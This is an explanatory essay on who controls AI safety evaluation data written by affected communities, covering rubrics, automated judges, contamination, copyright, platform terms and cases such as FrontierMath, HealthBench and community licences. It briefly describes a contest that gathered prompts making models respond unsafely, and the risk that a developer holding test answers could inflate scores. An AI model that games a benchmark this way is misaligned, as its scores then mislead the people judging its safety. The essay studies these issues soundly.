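# Who Controls Safety Evaluation Data Produced by Affected Communities

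## What is community-built safety evaluation data, and what does controlling it mean?

Safety evaluation data is the material that researchers, companies and regulators use to judge whether an AI model behaves harmfully. It consists of test items, reference answers, scoring rubrics (the criteria for marking a reply), human ratings, and the tested models' recorded outputs. AI developers and university laboratories wrote most of the early tests. More recently, people who experience the harm, or who treat and advise those who do, have begun to write their own tests.

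The usual argument for this is that outsiders do not know what to ask. *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals*, from the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, mentions two groups whose questions standard tests do not answer. Civic activists in Taiwan want to know whether a model can summarise policy proposals without a partisan tilt, and domestic violence support networks in Mexico need to know whether one can sustain trauma-informed counselling in Spanish.

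### From test item to score

The simplest test item is a question with one right answer. In an example from the documentation for testing software made by AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model has to work out where she will look for it. The reference answer is "pantry". The software sends the question to the model, records the reply and compares it with the reference answer. Safety items seldom have one right answer. There is no single right reply to a distressed teenager, for example, so the people who design the test write a rubric, and a person or a second model marks the reply against it.

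*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to 13- to 17-year-olds who write about their mental health. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, each with an opening message, facts the teenager might reveal later, and a description of a safe reply. A language model played the teenager in conversations of up to 20 exchanges with 18 chatbots. Another model graded each transcript on 22 criteria, such as whether the chatbot responded to an indirect sign of suicide risk, marking each one that applied as pass, partial or fail. The chatbots failed 43.3 percent of the time with no added instructions, and 24.9 percent when standing instructions stated the user's age and put safety first.

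Each part of that number depends on a choice someone made. Under the counting rule, a chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of the conversation. Counting the versions separately would give a lower rate from the same transcripts. The number also depends on the judge, which matched the majority of clinicians on 91 percent of 612 checks, but most of those checks concerned whether a criterion applied at all. On the 58 checks of replies to which a criterion did apply, agreement was 0.66, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

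Tests of image models follow the same steps, but the item is a prompt such as "a photo of a guide cane" and the output is a picture. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), an interview study of people who build benchmarks, uses a working definition of a benchmark as a set of prompts or tasks and a scoring metric.

Evaluation data differs from training data in how it is used, and the same file can serve as either. In training, a developer adjusts the model until its outputs fit the examples; in evaluation, the tester leaves the model unchanged and records what it does. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 human ratings of chatbot replies and used them to fine-tune models (to train existing models further), but the ratings could as easily have formed part of a test. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human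 Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) points out that about 1,000 well-chosen examples can be enough to fine-tune a model for a specialised task. Even a small test is therefore useful as training data, but training on it spoils it as a test. This is because of contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data, which means that the score no longer shows what the model does on unseen cases.

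### Affected communities and domain experts

An affected community is a group whose members bear the harm that a test should detect, such as blind people or speakers of a particular language. A domain expert writes or grades tests using professional knowledge. One person can be both a community member and a domain expert, such as a psychiatrist with bipolar disorder, but the two roles involve different knowledge and interests.

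SAFE-Teen relied on clinical experts, who wrote the scenarios and judged whether the simulated teenagers sounded real. No adolescents checked the replies. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a Microsoft test for harms to disabled people, gave the affected community a larger role. More than 100 disabled people joined five workshops on how models fail them, and disabled contributors then had an effective veto over the categories of harm. The test excluded any harm they did not recognise as meaningful, even if it was easy to measure.

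Both groups want fewer dangerous replies, but they can disagree about what a safe outcome is. A reply could pass a clinician's test but fail one from a peer specialist, someone who supports others from their own experience of mental illness. The added instructions in SAFE-Teen told chatbots to direct teenagers in immediate danger to emergency or crisis support. *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (2026), a study with service users and peer specialists, warns against defaults that push people towards the police and calls for resources that avoid forced hospitalisation.

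Patients and clinicians also see the same conversation differently. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), clinicians tended to rate the consultations of AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, more favourably than the patients did. Most patients were favourable too, but they were less positive about whether the system was honest and would keep their information confidential.

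Professions also have their authority at stake in who writes a benchmark. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) presents a Latin American benchmark platform and invites professional communities to define what counts as correct in their fields. It argues that a health benchmark needs the profession's authority behind it to influence purchasing and practice. A patients' group may instead want a test that catches models repeating the profession's mistakes.

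Experts disagree among themselves, and so do community members. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists score 360 AI replies with a shared rubric. Inter-rater reliability was between 0.087 and 0.295, below the usual minimum of 0.40, and the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Jafari and colleagues used interviews to trace the disagreement to different clinical philosophies, with one putting safety first and another keeping the patient engaged. Disabled raters in DisaBench likewise agreed barely more than chance on whether a reply showed pity. The view attributed to experts or to a community therefore often depends on a rule that somebody has chosen for settling disagreements.

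### Does it matter who writes the test?

The most direct evidence comes from *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026). The team held hour-long online workshops with 27 people: ten blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Participants looked at generated images and real photographs of two objects from their own culture, argued over which ones could represent the object in public, and listed what a good picture must show. The researchers turned these lists into yes-or-no criteria, 48 in all for six objects, and dropped the ones that participants disputed. An image counted as culturally appropriate only if it met every criterion for its object.

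The team then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write rubrics for the same objects. For the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, the community's rubric and GPT-4o's overlapped a good deal. For the braille notetaker, a device for reading and writing by touch, GPT-4o's rubric required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. Its rubric for the Mridangam, a South Indian drum, left out the black circular membrane that gives the drum its tone. Some of the community's criteria reflected what participants wanted as well as facts about the object. Many notetakers have an ordinary QWERTY keyboard, so technical knowledge alone would not have produced the blind participants' preference for pictures with a braille one. They preferred it because it shows tactile culture and supports their campaign for public spending on accessible technology.

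The team's researchers applied the community rubrics to 50 new images of each object, from five image models, and had GPT-4o judge the images using the same rubrics.

| Object | Appropriate, human marking | Appropriate, GPT-4o marking | Agreement between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% |
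| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% |

The automatic judge was too generous on five of the six objects, and passed 17 percent of the racing boat images when the human marker passed none. Even when a community writes the rubric, part of what it meant can be lost if someone else picks the judge. The study is small. Its rubrics matched participants' views for over 80 percent of images, but the researchers checked this using the same judgements they had used to build the rubrics.

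DisaBench found similar evidence for text. It ran two automatic filters, one for hate speech and one for general moderation, over responses that human annotators had labelled harmful. The filters caught 1 and 2 percent of them. This is partly because such filters look for overt abuse, but the harms at issue were things like telling a blind cook to touch a hot pan. Four annotators with lived experience of disability labelled the responses in pairs and disagreed on 143 of 525. The final decision on all 143 went to a fifth person, an expert in attacking models to find their faults, who had no lived experience of disability and noticed fewer of the subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the category.

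Changing who rates the answers, while leaving the test as it is, gives communities a weaker form of influence. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, reports that demographic groups rate the same responses differently. It concludes that a single label can reflect one group's idea of harm without this being stated, and calls for benchmark developers to state whose values the judgements reflect. Its evidence comes from Ali and colleagues, who asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to gender-related prompts. Men rated the replies 18 percent less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44 percent higher for emotional awareness than white participants did. People within each group also disagreed widely, with agreement scores on toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44.

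The differences between groups look real but modest for images. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues had 637 raters from 30 demographic groups judge 1,000 images shown with their prompts. The selection favoured images on which earlier raters had disagreed. The probability that a woman gave a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, and the probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a white rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters, mostly in the US and UK, chose between two courses of action in short scenarios, and their preferences were similar across demographic groups.

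A rater's demographic group is a rough proxy for their experience, and a demographically balanced panel of raters does not replace having the community write the test. The larger effects seem to come from who decides what to ask and what counts as failure. None of these studies had a community and a panel of experts write competing tests and run both on the same models. That experiment would show how much authorship alone affects a score.

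### Seven powers over a test

The people who write a test don't necessarily control it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) locates power in whoever designs and maintains a test, since that organisation decides what to measure, how to weight it and when to retire the test. But these roles and decisions can belong to different people.

In an invented example, a patients' association writes 400 test cases on harmful medical advice. In one, a woman with kidney disease asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen to take for back pain. Under the rubric, a reply fails if it gives a dose without warning her about the danger to her kidneys. A developer, a university and a regulator all ask for the cases.

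| Power | What its holder decides | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| See | Who may read the items, answers and rubrics | The university wants to look for medical errors |
| Run | Who may test a model on the items | The regulator wants scores for chatbots already on sale |
| Train | Who may use the items to change a model | The developer wants its model to stop making these mistakes |
| Publish | Who may release results, and when | The association wants to warn patients; the developer wants time to fix the fault first |
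| Correct or retire | Who may amend an item or end its use | Medical guidance changes and some reference answers become wrong |
| Share in proceeds | Who gets paid if the data earns money | A testing firm sells certificates based on the cases |
| Withdraw | Who may end another party's use of the data | Members object to a new use of cases drawn from their own illnesses |

Real projects divide these powers. The US standards agency NIST separates running a test from seeing its data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, its new programme tests models on data withheld from them beforehand, and participants must accept an agreement and rules. For *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, one body collects tasks from contributors and another decides which to admit. In DisaBench, disabled contributors could veto a category of harm, while the Microsoft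 team planned to release the prompts and model outputs publicly and held back the individual annotations to protect the annotators' privacy. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were consulted but did not own the results.

Inviting affected communities to submit proposals does not by itself give them control over what a benchmark measures. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) invite experts and affected communities to propose what a shared platform should measure. Each proposal needs a justification, such as peer-reviewed publications or research findings, which a clinician can supply more easily than a patients' group can. The platform then converts the proposal into metrics and scenarios, so being able to propose a criterion does not mean being able to decide its final form.

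The central conflict is between openness and secrecy, but resolving it would not settle how much control the people who wrote the test cases have. Openness lets others find wrong answers, repeat a result and carry out an independent audit, which is an examination by someone whom neither the developer nor the test's owner controls. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for openness, with registration or delayed release for items that need protection. Secrecy keeps a test valid because a developer cannot train on items it has never had. If the association publishes its 400 cases, the developer can train on them without asking. If the association gives them to the university to guard, the university becomes the steward, the body that holds the data and decides who can use it, and the patients have to ask it for access too. In both cases, the developer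 remains free to do nothing about a bad score.

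## Who owns the tests when someone else pays for or hosts them?

By default, the person who writes a test item owns the copyright in it. If twenty volunteers in the hypothetical patients' association write the 400 cases, each volunteer owns the wording of their own cases. Organising the work does not by itself give the association any copyright. But an employment contract, a commissioning agreement or a website's terms often transfers ownership to someone else before anyone runs the test.

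### What copyright covers

Copyright protects the wording of a test case but not the idea behind it. The association could stop a company from copying its case about ibuprofen and kidney disease word for word, but not from reading the case, noticing that chatbots miss this danger, and writing fifty cases of its own. This is a serious gap for an affected community because knowing where models fail is often worth more than the wording of the cases.

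Very short test items may have no copyright. US law requires a minimum of creativity, and the US Copyright Office does not register single words or short phrases. The prompt "a photo of a guide cane" would almost certainly not qualify, nor would the reference answer "pantry". A clinical scenario several sentences long normally would. Rubrics are harder to classify. A criterion like "warns about kidney damage" is a medical point in four words, but a long rubric with its own examples and explanations is protected like other prose. The tested models' replies usually have no copyright in the US because the law requires a human author.

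US law can protect an original selection or arrangement of items even when the items themselves are unprotected, and that right initially belongs to whoever selected them. The EU also gives a separate database right to whoever invested substantially in gathering or checking the contents. Both rules tend to favour the organiser or funder over the people who wrote the items.

Paying for a test does not by itself transfer the copyright. Employers generally own what their employees write for their job, but freelancers in the US and UK keep the copyright unless they sign it away. The US Copyright Act lists tests and their answer material among the few kinds of commissioned work that a signed agreement can turn into a "work made for hire", which makes the commissioner the legal author and owner from the start.

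Contracts can also protect material that copyright does not. A non-disclosure agreement can require a writer to keep even a six-word prompt secret. But it binds only the people who signed it, so it gives little protection once an item has leaked.

### What platforms take

Contest and crowdwork websites settle these questions in the terms users accept when they join. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, gives ownership of a worker's output to whoever posted the task. AIcrowd, a site for machine-learning contests, lets users keep ownership under its *Terms of Use* but takes a perpetual, irrevocable and transferable licence to use their material for any purpose, unless a particular contest has other rules. Users who grant this licence cannot later withdraw their work.

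Zindi, a platform for data-science contests in Africa, takes more rights from prize winners than from other users. Under its *Terms of Use*, winners assign the worldwide copyright in their solutions to Zindi or the contest's host, and waive their moral rights in the code, including the right to claim authorship. Zindi takes a free licence to copy, change and distribute anything users post through the site's interactive features.

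Some organisers ask contributors for less. The Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms*, for a question-writing contest sponsored by the data company Scale AI, require entrants to confirm that their work is original and that they own any copyright in it. The terms do not transfer that copyright, though they refer to further terms and conditions. Only entrants whose questions the organisers select can win a prize.

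### FrontierMath: a developer owns the questions

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, and the best models at the time solved about 2 percent of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2 percent. OpenAI's support for the benchmark became public the same day, in an acknowledgment Epoch had added to its paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

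Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes its arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing. OpenAI would own those 50 too, but would receive only the problem statements, not the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models on the whole set and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else.

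Many of the mathematicians had not known this. According to a post on the forum LessWrong that The Decoder cites, most believed that only Epoch would use their work. Fortune (2025) says an Epoch contractor wrote the post and complained that the organisation had not kept contributors informed. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep their problems confidential, while the developer with perhaps the most to gain from a high score had most of the answers.

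Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. Epoch later said that the agreement required it to get OpenAI's permission before naming the company publicly, but did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. Epoch could therefore have told the mathematicians the fact that mattered most to many of them.

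According to Besiroglu, OpenAI verbally agreed with Epoch not to train models on the problems. A spoken promise is hard to enforce, and outsiders cannot readily check even a written one. A developer that has the answers can also benefit without training on any of the test items, by scoring many experimental versions of a model and keeping the changes that raise the score. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke its promise. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed the o3 score was accurate, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out set.

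Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It also began contacting existing contributors individually.

### What changed at Epoch

OpenAI's rights over the original benchmark largely stayed in place. When Epoch AI published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the private benchmark had 290 problems in its three lower tiers and 48 in Tier 4, a harder research-level set that OpenAI had also commissioned. OpenAI had all 290 lower-tier problems and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 Tier 4 problems with their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. Withholding those 20 gave Tier 4 stronger protection than the original plan, under which OpenAI would see every question.

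The held-out problems allowed a rough check of whether access helped. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the lower-tier problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent of the others, as one would expect if it did. On Tier 4 the pattern reversed, and the model solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 percent of those it had never seen. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a comparison on sets this small can miss a moderate advantage.

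Epoch also kept the power to correct the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the benchmark. The public can read only 12 of the 338 problems in the new version. Many of the errors had presumably been there for more than a year while companies and journalists quoted the scores. Mathematicians outside the project could not look for these errors, and Epoch could not have shown them the commissioned problems without OpenAI's permission.

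The corrected Tier 4 was a useful measure for about three months. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98 percent. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, and Epoch now discloses this and the source of the funding on the results page.

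Epoch's newer projects have different terms. FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, each with a program that checks a proposed answer. Anyone can read the questions, but Epoch charges for the checking programs. When it launched the pilot with a grant from Schmidt Sciences, Epoch committed in *FrontierMath* to offer access uniformly and never exclusively. A buyer whose model solves a problem must tell Epoch and the mathematician who contributed it, and all three share the right to publish the solution. Contributors may still work on their own problems.

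Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* states that Epoch alone owns Open Problems, and that OpenAI was the only buyer of access to the checking programs as of July 2026. This is a clear improvement over OpenAI's ownership of an earlier test, though some of the money still comes from OpenAI. As the only customer, OpenAI can still influence Epoch, but it cannot forbid Epoch to sell the same access to Google or Anthropic.

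Epoch made all the problems and testing code public for another benchmark. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Developers could not obtain the answers in advance because no one knew a solution to any of the problems when the test began. GPT-6 Astra solved two in the official run. Epoch expects solutions to enter training data eventually, and plans to exclude problems solved before a model's training ended. Few communities could copy this design. A patients' association tests for dangers that doctors already understand, so someone has to write down the answers and decide who sees them.

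### HealthBench: a developer publishes the questions

OpenAI took the opposite approach with HealthBench, a test of how models handle conversations about health. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who practise across 60 countries. The test contains 5,000 conversations, each with a rubric written by physicians. OpenAI released both the conversations and the rubrics.

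Because HealthBench is public, outsiders can examine and test it in ways that FrontierMath does not allow. Researchers can read every rubric and look for medical mistakes. The *HealthBench* documentation in Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests, shows how to run the benchmark on other models and choose which model acts as judge. The default judge is GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, but a sceptical researcher can replace it. The software also accepts a local copy of the data, so a researcher who thinks a rubric is wrong can edit it and see how the scores change. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, welcomed the open dataset and the physician-written criteria as a first step, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

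The drawback of releasing HealthBench publicly is that almost nothing prevents developers from training on it. OpenAI's repository for the benchmark carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the material if they keep the copyright notice. The repository has no evaluation-only term, which would permit testing but forbid training. HealthBench's rubrics are particularly useful for training because a developer can have a second model mark each practice reply against them and reward the better ones. For a public file like this, the remaining safeguards are the developers' own restraint and a canary string, a unique marker that lets them filter the file out of their training data.

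The physicians' contracts do not appear to be public, so it is unclear what OpenAI paid them, whether they assigned their copyright, and whether they knew that any company would be free to train on their work. They probably signed away most of their control, because OpenAI needed some transfer or licence from them to release the rubrics on these terms. Some may have been glad to sign, since training on good rubrics might make chatbots safer. But any who wanted the test to remain an independent check on OpenAI would have had reason to object.

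### The African benchmark: a contest collects the questions

The African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark came from a contest that Zindi ran in March and April 2026 with support from the GSMA, the trade body for mobile network operators. Participants looked for prompts in African languages that made language models respond unsafely. Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) required each entry to include the prompt in its original language and in English, the model's reply, and labels for the type of risk.

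The 320 participants submitted 42,329 entries, of which 4,216 were kept. meganomaly (2026) explained the selection for Zindi in *Final Scores Are Live 🙌 Congrats to the winners!*. The organisers removed invalid and duplicate entries, then several language models scored the rest for quality, including whether an entry showed a real failure and was culturally specific. An entry also had to produce the unsafe reply reliably. The final set includes entries from 307 contributors. Zindi counts 18 African languages, but eight of them account for 95 percent of the tests, according to figures from GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*.

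Participants had less control over the test than these numbers suggest. The organisers wrote the list of risk categories, and language models did much of the judging. The contest was open to everyone, so participants did not have to belong to a community that speaks one of the languages.

The published rules do not settle who owns the entries. The contest page allows people to use and share "challenge data" under CC BY-SA 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that permits commercial use if users give credit and release any adaptations on the same terms. But this permission appears in a passage on the datasets participants may use, and it does not clearly cover their submissions. Zindi's *Full rules, competitions terms, and submission guidelines* allow contest data to be open or to belong solely to Zindi and the host, but this wording, too, fits material supplied to participants.

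The rules for winners are also unclear. The top three had to assign the copyright in their "winning solution" to Zindi, and the general terms extend this to every prize-winner. Both sets of rules describe the solution as code, but these participants wrote prompts. The text seems to come from a template for prediction contests, since it also tells entrants to submit raw probabilities. The most likely reading is that participants who won no prize kept whatever copyright their prompts had, and that Zindi relies on its broad licence over user content. Mauritian law governs Zindi's terms, and a court there might read them differently.

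The terms of release are also uncertain. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* gives a publication date of 29 July 2026 and describes the benchmark as public, but GSMA's announcement gives no licence or download link. The organisers have not published scores for any model, so the benchmark does not yet show which systems fail.

Participants competed for points on Zindi's ranking and five prizes totalling $5,000, or about $1.19 for each test in the final set. Teams could have up to four members, so at most 20 of the 307 contributors shared the money.

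### The three tests compared

| Power | FrontierMath, Tiers 1–4 | HealthBench | African benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | Epoch sees everything and OpenAI most of it; the public sees twelve problems | Anyone | Reportedly public, but the route to the file is unclear |
| Run | Epoch on any model; OpenAI on the problems it has | Anyone | Anyone who can get the file |
| Train | OpenAI promised verbally not to | The licence permits it | Permitted if CC BY-SA applies |
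| Publish results | Epoch, on any model; OpenAI, on its own | Anyone | No stated limit; the organisers have released no scores |
| Correct or retire | Epoch | OpenAI for the official version; anyone for their own copy | Not stated |
| Share in proceeds | No known right for contributors | No known right for contributors | Five prizes, and no stated share after that |
| Withdraw | No known right for contributors | Impractical after release | No stated right |

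None of the published terms gives the people who wrote the items a vote on any of these powers. FrontierMath's contract divided control between Epoch and OpenAI, while HealthBench's licence gave most of it to the public, including every rival developer. Nobody outside the African benchmark project can say exactly who controls that benchmark, which may deter cautious companies from using it.

HealthBench is the easiest to audit independently because anyone can reproduce its scores and dispute its rubrics. FrontierMath is better protected against models being trained on its problems, at least the held-out ones, but outsiders have to rely on Epoch to find errors.

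### Unpaid work and uninformed work

In *Democratic Perspectives and Institutional Capture of Crowdsourced Evaluations*, sarin and Bao argue that companies describe collecting tests from the public as democratic while using it to obtain free labour. Contributors supply ratings in narrow forms that suit the developer, seldom get to debate with one another, and have little say over how the results are used. Deliberation would take more of contributors' time, so sarin and Bao warn that inviting it would capture still more unpaid work unless contributors also gained real power over the system.

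The African contest fits much of this description. Hundreds of people did skilled work for a small chance of a prize, and far richer organisations can now use the results. But the contest page listed the prizes in advance and said the aim was a reusable benchmark, and some participants probably valued the practice, the ranking points or the cause. They still had no clear answer about what they were giving up.

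The FrontierMath complaint was mainly about what contributors were told, and paying them does not resolve it. A mathematician might happily sell a problem for an independent test but refuse to sell it to a company building the models being tested, and contributors who did not know the buyer could not make that choice.

Defenders of commissioned tests reply that expert work is expensive and that nobody else would pay for it. Epoch approached several possible funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, and it names payments to mathematicians as the main cost of Open Problems. Without a developer's money, the original FrontierMath might have been much smaller or not existed. But the need for funding doesn't explain why the developer should own the questions. Epoch has since sold OpenAI access to Open Problems on terms that leave ownership with Epoch and give contributors a right to publish.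 Taking the FrontierMath money didn't require silence either, since Epoch's contract already allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor.

Other projects keep their tests secret only temporarily. First Proof (2026) tests AI systems on research problems in mathematics, then releases the problems, solutions, referee reports and costs. Because it publishes everything, it must find new problems and pay for new work each round. Its October round needed thirty expert reviewers to grade the answers to only ten problems.

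Epoch also negotiated its better terms from a stronger position than most communities have. By 2026 it had a well-known benchmark and a foundation grant, and OpenAI wanted what it was selling. A small patients' association with one offer of funding might have to choose between a developer's standard contract and no test.

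## What can a community licence require, and can it be enforced?

A community licence has terms set by a community, or by someone else for it, and often limits use or requires users to share benefits. It suits groups with little bargaining power because they can attach it to a file without negotiating. The hypothetical patients' association could publish its 400 cases with a paragraph forbidding companies to train on them. The paragraph's legal effect would depend on whether the companies needed the association's permission to do so.

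### Permission and promises

A licence is permission to do something that the law would otherwise forbid. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) takes this definition from a seventeenth-century English case. Suppose the association lets anyone copy its cases on condition that they do not train a model on them. A developer that copies the cases for training has no permission, so it may have infringed the copyright even if nobody at the company read the licence. In Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008), a US appeals court upheld conditions of this kind in a free public licence for software.

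A licence can set conditions only on uses that need permission. Nobody needs permission to learn that chatbots overlook kidney disease by reading a test case, to copy a phrase too short for copyright, or to make copies that a legal exception allows. Creative Commons, a non-profit that publishes free standard licences for text, images and data, states in its licences that they do not restrict such uses.

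A contract binds only the people who agree to it. Under gated access, users must identify themselves and accept stated terms before they can download a file. Hugging Face, a widely used website for sharing AI datasets, lets owners set up a gate like this. Like a non-disclosure agreement, the terms can go further than copyright, for example by covering reworded cases or requiring users to report results. If a researcher accepts the terms and then posts the file on an open website, the association has a contract claim against the researcher, but it would have to rely on copyright against a developer whose software later collects the copy.

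US courts also disagree about whether a contract can forbid copying that copyright law would allow. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), an appeals court enforced the licence terms of a telephone directory on CD-ROM, although it assumed that the listings had no copyright. The lyrics website Genius claimed that Google had broken its terms by copying lyrics, but in 2022 another appeals court held that copyright law displaced the claim. A promise to do more than refrain from copying, such as a promise to report a score, is probably safer from such a ruling.

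### Three disability organisations write their own terms

In *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) tested whether communities without lawyers could write their own licences. They worked with three organisations that represent people with dwarfism or vision impairments. Each organisation had a dataset of 400 photographs showing how its members wanted AI image generators to portray them, with annotations for training and evaluating models.

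The researchers first interviewed each organisation's project lead for about 90 minutes on how it makes decisions and handles members' data. They then held a 90-minute webinar for all three on copyright and open licensing. Finally, each lead spent an hour filling in a worksheet with a researcher's help. The leads could start from CC0, which gives up all rights, or from CC BY-SA, the licence on Zindi's contest page, which requires users to give credit and share adaptations under the same terms. They then added their own clauses on credit, permitted uses, banned uses and community values.

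All three organisations chose CC BY-SA because they associated its conditions with community ownership, but each added different terms. A Kenyan organisation, many of whose members are children, had seen people turn images of disabled people into memes. It allowed copying and AI training or evaluation but forbade remixing and modification. The second organisation allowed most uses but banned facial recognition, policing and military uses, and attempts to identify the people pictured. It also required every use to support values such as disability justice. The third, which represents people with dwarfism, excluded media and for-profit companies and any pharmaceutical or entertainment use. It had long refused to let drug marketers use its community's materials, and it listed wrestling and circus performance among the settings its licence forbids.

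The leads said the exercise helped them understand data governance, but they had fewer choices than the worksheet suggests. They could not keep the photographs private, because the project had asked the organisations to release their datasets openly. Both starting licences also allow modification and commercial use, which some of the leads wanted to forbid.

### Do the added bans work?

Bans on remixing and on for-profit users contradict CC BY-SA. The worksheet explained that CC BY-SA allows remixing and commercial use, then invited the leads to add restrictions.

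Under a Creative Commons licence, people who receive material may not add restrictions when they pass it on, but the copyright owner can offer it on any terms. However, Creative Commons does not let anyone use its name for a licence with altered terms, and its standard text treats any other agreement about the material as separate from the licence. If the Kenyan organisation labels its dataset "CC BY-SA 4.0" and puts the ban on remixing in a note underneath, a user could reasonably rely on the standard licence and ignore the note. The organisation could not then withdraw the permission, because the licence is irrevocable.

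The organisations would do better to drop the Creative Commons name and write all their terms into one custom licence. For the ban on remixing alone, the Kenyan organisation could use CC BY-ND, a standard licence that forbids sharing altered versions but was not an option on the worksheet.

Some of the additions are also hard to apply. Developers usually crop or resize photographs before training on them, so the Kenyan organisation may have forbidden a step in the training it meant to allow. A court would struggle to decide whether a particular use supports disability justice. Share-alike may give less control than the leads hoped, because it covers adapted versions of the photographs and it is unsettled whether a model trained on them counts as an adapted version. Choksi and colleagues kept the full licences confidential, and the final wording may deal with some of these problems.

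The Kenyan lead asked whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that users would respect them, and whether the owner or Hugging Face would monitor compliance. The lead of the dwarfism organisation took some comfort in thinking that people on Hugging Face are familiar with licences. That familiarity is weak protection, because anyone can open an account and a company can understand a licence and still ignore it. Choksi and colleagues accept that a licence cannot provide monitoring or enforcement, and want hosting platforms to log access and help communities get misused data taken down.

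### Kaitiakitanga

Communities and their lawyers have also written licences from scratch. One of the earliest for AI data is the *Kaitiakitanga License* from Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand. *Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship, and the organisation's article *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* connects it with Māori authority over data. The licence has several versions for different tools and datasets. In the preamble, Te Hiku Media argues that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from public data, and that by simply opening access "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally".

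In the version of the licence for Kaituhi, a transcription tool, the first clause keeps guardianship with Te Hiku Media and the second restricts use. In the version for Rongo, a pronunciation app, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of the data that users share. The licence therefore covers data contributed by speakers as well as material taken by developers.

Te Hiku Media calls the text a living licence and expects to change it. This lets the community respond to new uses, but developers cannot be sure what terms they will face later. Someone also has to answer enquiries about the licence. In *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*, updated in October 2023, Te Hiku Media said its small team could not answer every request and would put Indigenous communities and their supporters first.

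### NOODL

Okorie and Omino, who teach law in South Africa and Kenya, developed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) in 2024 with other African researchers. They object that standard open licences treat a small research group in Kenya and a global technology company alike, although only the company has the computers and money to turn the data into a product quickly. They draw on a 2022 ruling by South Africa's Constitutional Court, which held that copyright law could not treat people with print and visual disabilities as if they had the same access to books as everyone else.

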